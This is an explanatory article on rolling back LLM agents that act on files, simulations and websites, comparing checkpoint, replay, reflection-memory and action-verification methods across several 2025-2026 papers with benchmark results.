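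## Rolling back agents that act on an environment

When a language model solves a maths problem, deleting a bad step undoes everything the step did. An agent's step is an action, such as editing a file or submitting a web form, and its effects remain after the software deletes the step's text. *Rollback* therefore restores the environment as well as the prefix.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet. It searched three cabinets, found only a spray bottle, and put that on the toilet instead. Deleting those steps from the text would have left the spray bottle on the toilet, with nothing in the remaining text to explain why it was there. The paper's system instead restored the simulation to a point before the agent picked up the spray bottle. It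 kept a note of what the cabinets contained, so the agent tried the countertop next and found the soap bottle there.

Restoring an agent's conversation without restoring its files can be worse than never going back. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 as the model. Agents that could not go back completed 62.2% of the tasks, and agents that could restore both their conversation and their files completed 87.8%. When only the conversation was restored, success fell to 43.9%, probably because the agent's picture of the files no longer matched them. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%.

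### Checkpoints and replay

A checkpoint pairs the agent's prefix with the state of the environment at that moment. The most direct way to store that state is to take a snapshot. AgentRewind keeps a hidden version history of the agent's working folder and adds an entry after every model call and tool call. To go back, it deletes files created since the checkpoint, reverts changed files, and restores deleted ones. It doesn't restore empty folders, most file permissions, or files it excludes by design, such as those holding passwords. It also can't undo anything outside the folder, including network requests and changes made by external services.

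Some environments have no general way to save a snapshot. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) resets the task and replays the recorded actions up to the chosen point in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of science experiments). Returning to step 40 this way takes 40 actions, and it works only if the same actions always have the same results. Replay is also dangerous when actions have outside effects, because an agent that sent an email at step 10 would send it again. AgentRewind avoids this by reading the earlier results from its log instead of rerunning the commands.

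Websites are harder to roll back because the agent can't save or reset the server. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses page addresses as checkpoints when a page has its own address and looks the same after a refresh. To return to an earlier state, the software opens the nearest such page in a second browser tab and repeats only the remaining clicks and form entries. Before each action, it compares the page with a stored copy. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged. But both tabs normally use the same account, so this is safe only if the repeated actions don't change anything on the server.

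### How Rollback-Induced Reflection decides to go back

Yu and colleagues' Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR) saves a checkpoint before each action and must then determine when to roll back, how far, and what to remember.

A review happens when the agent requests one or when a set number of steps have passed since the last review. A request alone doesn't cause a rollback. A language model, called the reviewer, reads the task, the recent actions and some simple counts, such as how many actions had no effect. It returns a verdict to continue or roll back, a diagnosis, any new facts about the environment, and an urgency score ρ between 0 and 1.

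The trigger is the reviewer's verdict, not a score from a trained PRM. The urgency score affects only the timing of the next review. If the reviewer decides to continue, the number of steps until that review is

$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max}-L_{\min}).$$

With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 0.75 triggers a review after 5 steps, and an urgency of 0 triggers one after 8.

The reviewer's instructions distinguish a failed action from a failed plan. If an action has no effect, the agent may simply be in the wrong place or need to do something else first, so the reviewer should normally let it continue. It should recommend a rollback when, for example, the agent is going in circles or an earlier decision has blocked the goal.

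The system then chooses a restart point in two stages. A model first picks a narrow range of checkpoints around the suspected cause. It then compares short descriptions of those states and should choose the latest one without the problem. In the soap bottle example, restarting from a checkpoint after the agent had picked up the spray bottle would have kept the mistake, while restarting from the beginning would have discarded the search of the cabinets. Written reasoning involves the same compromise, but here the system judges the state of the environment as well as the text.

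Before restoring the checkpoint, the system updates a memory that survives the rollback. The memory has four parts:

- the task's objective, which never changes;
- facts about how the environment works, such as what a tool needs before it can run;
- milestones that earlier attempts reached, recorded as history;
- an explanation of why the latest attempt failed, which replaces the previous explanation.

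The memory leaves out the agent's current location, what it is carrying and its progress, because the rollback changes all of these. An observation such as "the file now has 20 rows" may be false after the restart if an abandoned action added the rows. The instructions therefore require each explanation of a failure to include the conditions when it happened. They also forbid unsupported general claims, such as that an object doesn't exist anywhere.

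### Results on three benchmarks

Yu and colleagues compared RIR with other methods on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and files. The agent and all parts of the recovery system used the same model. The table gives success rates with DeepSeek-V3. ReAct is an agent without a recovery mechanism. After a failure, Reflexion restarts the task with a written lesson. GA-Rollback, a method from 2025, periodically inspects the run and restores an earlier state when it finds an unreliable step.

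| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no recovery | 85.8% | 67.9% | 34.9% | 62.9% |
| Reflexion | 77.6% | 62.4% | 34.2% | 58.1% |
| GA-Rollback | 62.7% | 53.5% | 27.0% | 47.7% |
| RIR | 94.0% | 76.8% | 37.5% | 69.4% |

RIR also had the highest average with the other two models. It raised success from 39.2% without recovery to 47.0% with Qwen3-14B, and from 71.9% to 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B. Its one loss was on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion scored 52.6% and RIR 50.7%. GAIA runs were limited to 24 steps, which left little room to try again after a rollback, while Reflexion could use up to 24 steps in each of two attempts.

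With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback did much worse than no recovery, so the ability to go back can do harm. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback rolled back 2.9 times per task, against 0.9 for RIR. Too many rollbacks can't be the whole explanation, because on ALFWorld it rolled back less often than RIR (0.2 times per task against 0.7) and still scored 31 points lower. With Qwen3-14B, the same method raised ALFWorld success from 67.2% to 77.6%. These figures come from Yu and colleagues' runs of GA-Rollback in their test setup.

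They also removed or changed parts of RIR on 271 ScienceWorld tasks, again with DeepSeek-V3.

| Version | Success | Reviews per task | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RIR | 76.8% | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| Fixed review schedule | 69.0% | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Reviews only when the agent asks | 73.4% | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Adaptive schedule, no agent requests | 72.3% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Fixed schedule, no agent requests | 74.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
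| Memory without rollback | 70.5% | 7.3 | none |
| Rollback without memory | 69.4% | 7.8 | 1.3 |

With the fixed schedule, the agent went through more reviews and rollbacks but solved fewer tasks. This suggests that the timing of reviews matters more than their number. However, the evidence for the urgency score is mixed. When the agent couldn't ask for reviews, the fixed schedule did slightly better than the adaptive one. With Qwen3-14B, the full method and its fixed-schedule version were practically tied, at 36.7% and 36.9%. With Qwen3.8-27B, the adaptive schedule helped again, by 3.3 points.

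Memory and rollback each added only one to three points to ReAct's 67.9%, but together they added almost nine. The choice of restart point also mattered, especially with Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 75.6% of tasks when it kept the memory and never rolled back. It solved fewer when it always restarted from the beginning (71.6%) or chose a checkpoint in a single pass (72.0%). Only the two-stage choice did better than never rolling back, at 79.7%. Yu and colleagues prove that the best possible policy that can restart from any point is at least as good as one with fewer choices, but a real selector can still choose badly.

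### When the memory is wrong

One failed ALFWorld run shows how a false lesson can stay in memory after the state that produced it is gone. The task was to put a clean cloth on the countertop. The agent picked up a hand towel, and since it could hold only one object, every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed these failures to the sink and the objects instead of the full hand. The memory then recorded that the agent couldn't interact with the cloth it needed.

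The first rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was still holding the towel. The fourth went back to a point where its hand was empty, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again. The memory still discouraged it from trying the cloth. The system rolled back nine times, six of them to the same checkpoint, before the agent ran out of steps.

In another failed run, the agent had to make red paper and found a recipe with the instruction to mix paper with red paint. It read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 times to refer to the paper in different ways, but never used the command "mix". Most of the restart points were reasonable, but the notes repeated the advice to find the correct name or method, which gave the agent nothing new to try.

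Rollback can also work when the agent misdiagnoses its mistake. In a ScienceWorld run, an agent tried to pick up a battery that was in another room, and the environment returned an unrecognised-command error. The agent thought the wording was the problem. After a rollback returned it to the room with the battery, the same command worked.

### Letting the agent decide

AgentRewind lets the agent decide whether to repair its current work or go back to a checkpoint. In the main tests, the agent makes this decision after submitting its work to an outside program, which checks it against a hidden list of requirements and describes the first one that fails. If the agent goes back, it chooses from a list of checkpoints and writes a note for itself to read after being restored.

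| Tasks completed | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Restarting with notes provides about 16 of the 26 points that GPT-5.4 gains over continuing. Returning to a chosen checkpoint adds the other 10, because the agent doesn't have to repeat its good work. In one task, a program with a wrong setting overwrote six damaged test files that had to stay unchanged. The agent couldn't recreate the originals by continuing. Restarting brought them back but erased its finished repairs, and it never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, changed the setting and finished the task.

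The tasks suit this method well because Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark around connected requirements and ordinary operations that are hard to reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, the gain over continuing was smaller (83.1% against 78.7%, or four tasks), and restarting with notes lowered success to 70.8%. The agent depends on outside checks to learn that something is wrong, and many real tasks don't have such a detailed checker.

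Ye and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide for itself when to go back. In their method, ReTRAIL, going back is one of the actions the model can choose, though a failure signal can also force it. They tested it on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and two puzzle games, MineSweeper and Sokoban. Average success was 71.2% when the model could not go back, 76.8% when it could go back during a single attempt, and 89.7% when it could also recover from failures, with up to three attempts.

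Five other trained models received the same ability to go back, but without ReTRAIL's training. Within a single attempt, this ability lowered average success for four of them by 0.6 to 1.6 points and raised it for the fifth by 0.3. These changes are about as small as the variation between runs, but they provide no evidence that the ability helps agents without that training.

ReTRAIL's training rewards the notes the model writes before going back. The reward is the progress of the new attempt minus the progress of the abandoned one from the same starting point. In ALFWorld, for example, if the abandoned attempt met a quarter of the goal conditions and the new one meets three quarters, the reward is 0.5. Training gives no such direct feedback on the choice of restart point, because the score for the model's actions stops when it goes back.

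Some of the largest gains depend on being able to undo a fatal mistake. In MineSweeper, success rose from 63.5% to 95.3% once the model could recover from failures. An agent that hits a mine and then goes back knows where that mine is, but a player in a normal game can't use that information because hitting a mine ends the game.

None of these three systems uses a trained step verifier to trigger rollback. Their results support rollback as a way to recover, but they don't show that a PRM's scores would trigger it at the right moment.

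### Scoring an action before it runs

A step verifier can also reject an action before the agent carries it out. The software then only has to delete the proposal and request another, as with a written step. But the verifier has to judge the action before its result is available. *PRO-CUA* (2026) trains computer-use agents with a PRM that judges whether an action would help, based on the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot marked with the proposed click location.

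*PRO-CUA* uses these verdicts only for training, where individual errors partly average out over many examples. It warns that when a PRM chooses between actions during a real run, a single wrong preference can determine what the agent does. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for PRMs that judge tool use, similarly argues that search over an agent's actions depends on accurate step scores.

WebOperator uses a reward model to score proposed web actions before the agent carries them out. It keeps untried actions from several pages in a queue and chooses among them by score, safety and progress so far. The agent goes back when an untried action from an earlier page ranks higher than the options on the current page. The generator proposes new actions when simple rules reject impossible ones, such as clicking a disabled button. A low score alone doesn't trigger new proposals. With GPT-4o, the whole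 system completed 54.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. That figure reflects the combined effects of the scores, rules, search and rollback.

*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score threshold to decide when to redraw actions. For each proposed action, a language model predicts the resulting page. A second model answers fixed questions about that prediction, and software converts the answers into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If no action reaches the threshold, the generator receives the reasons and proposes new actions before the agent acts.

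The system completed 24.5% of 233 tasks in VisualWebArena and 16.0% of 300 tasks on live websites in Online-Mind2Web. These were gains of 1.8 and 1.3 points, or about four tasks on each benchmark. Redraws may account for only part of the gains, because the system also uses advice from the predicting model before proposing actions. The score that triggers redraws comes from a language model judge, which the paper doesn't describe as a trained PRM. The results are therefore weak evidence for PRM-triggered redraws.

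When the system reaches its limit on redraws, it carries out the highest-scoring action even if every score was below the threshold. Systems that produce written reasoning often do the same. This fallback is sensible when the action is scrolling down a page, but for a payment it would be safer to stop and ask a person.

### Actions that can't be undone

Checking an action before the agent takes it can prevent damage, but requires predicting what the action will do. Undoing the action afterwards relies on what actually happened, but only works if someone notices the mistake and the checkpoint covers everything the action changed.

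Zhuang and colleagues compared AgentRewind with having a separate 4-billion-parameter model review every action for safety. With GPT-5.4, the review cut success from 62.2% to 34.1%, while AgentRewind reached 87.8%. With GPT-5.4 mini, the reviewed agent scored 36.2%, slightly above the 33.7% for continuing without review. The reviewing model looked for unsafe actions and was told not to block weak ones, and the software also blocked an action whenever the reviewer's reply was unreadable. The comparison shows how much an overly strict filter can reduce success, but it provides little evidence about a verifier trained to judge progress.

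Some actions can't be undone, so a check beforehand is the only protection. Yu and colleagues give the example of a sent email. Zhuang and colleagues list network requests and calls to external services, and Dihan and colleagues include submitting certain forms, deleting items and logging out. Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the checkpoint system. For example, an ordinary command can permanently delete old versions of a project, but AgentRewind can restore them if it has saved a copy.

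A simple calculation shows why these actions need a stricter threshold. Suppose 5% of fresh actions are wrong, and measure all costs in redraws. If a wrong action can't be undone and costs as much as 100 redraws, it pays to replace a proposed action once its chance of being wrong exceeds 6%. If the agent can undo the action, so that a mistake costs only five redraws, the limit rises to 25%. (Redrawing costs 1 and leaves a 5% risk, so the limit is 0.05 plus 1 divided by the cost of a mistake.)

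Even a fairly good verifier leaves considerable risk over a long run. With the earlier rates of 20% misses and 10% false alarms, about 1.2% of accepted actions would be wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake over 50 irreversible actions would be over 40%. An agent can lower this risk by taking fewer such actions or delaying them until it has more information.

WebOperator follows the second approach. It tries safe actions first and keeps at most one destructive action in a full queue. Before acting, it treats most button clicks and Enter key presses as potentially destructive, with exceptions for labels such as "back" and "search". After each action, it checks the type of request the browser sent, classifying requests that only fetch data as safe and those that normally send or delete data as destructive.

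The second test is more direct, but it comes too late to prevent the action. If it shows that an action was destructive, WebOperator marks all earlier states as invalid and starts a new search from the current page. The old checkpoints might still open, but the account or shopping basket they show could have changed since they were saved.
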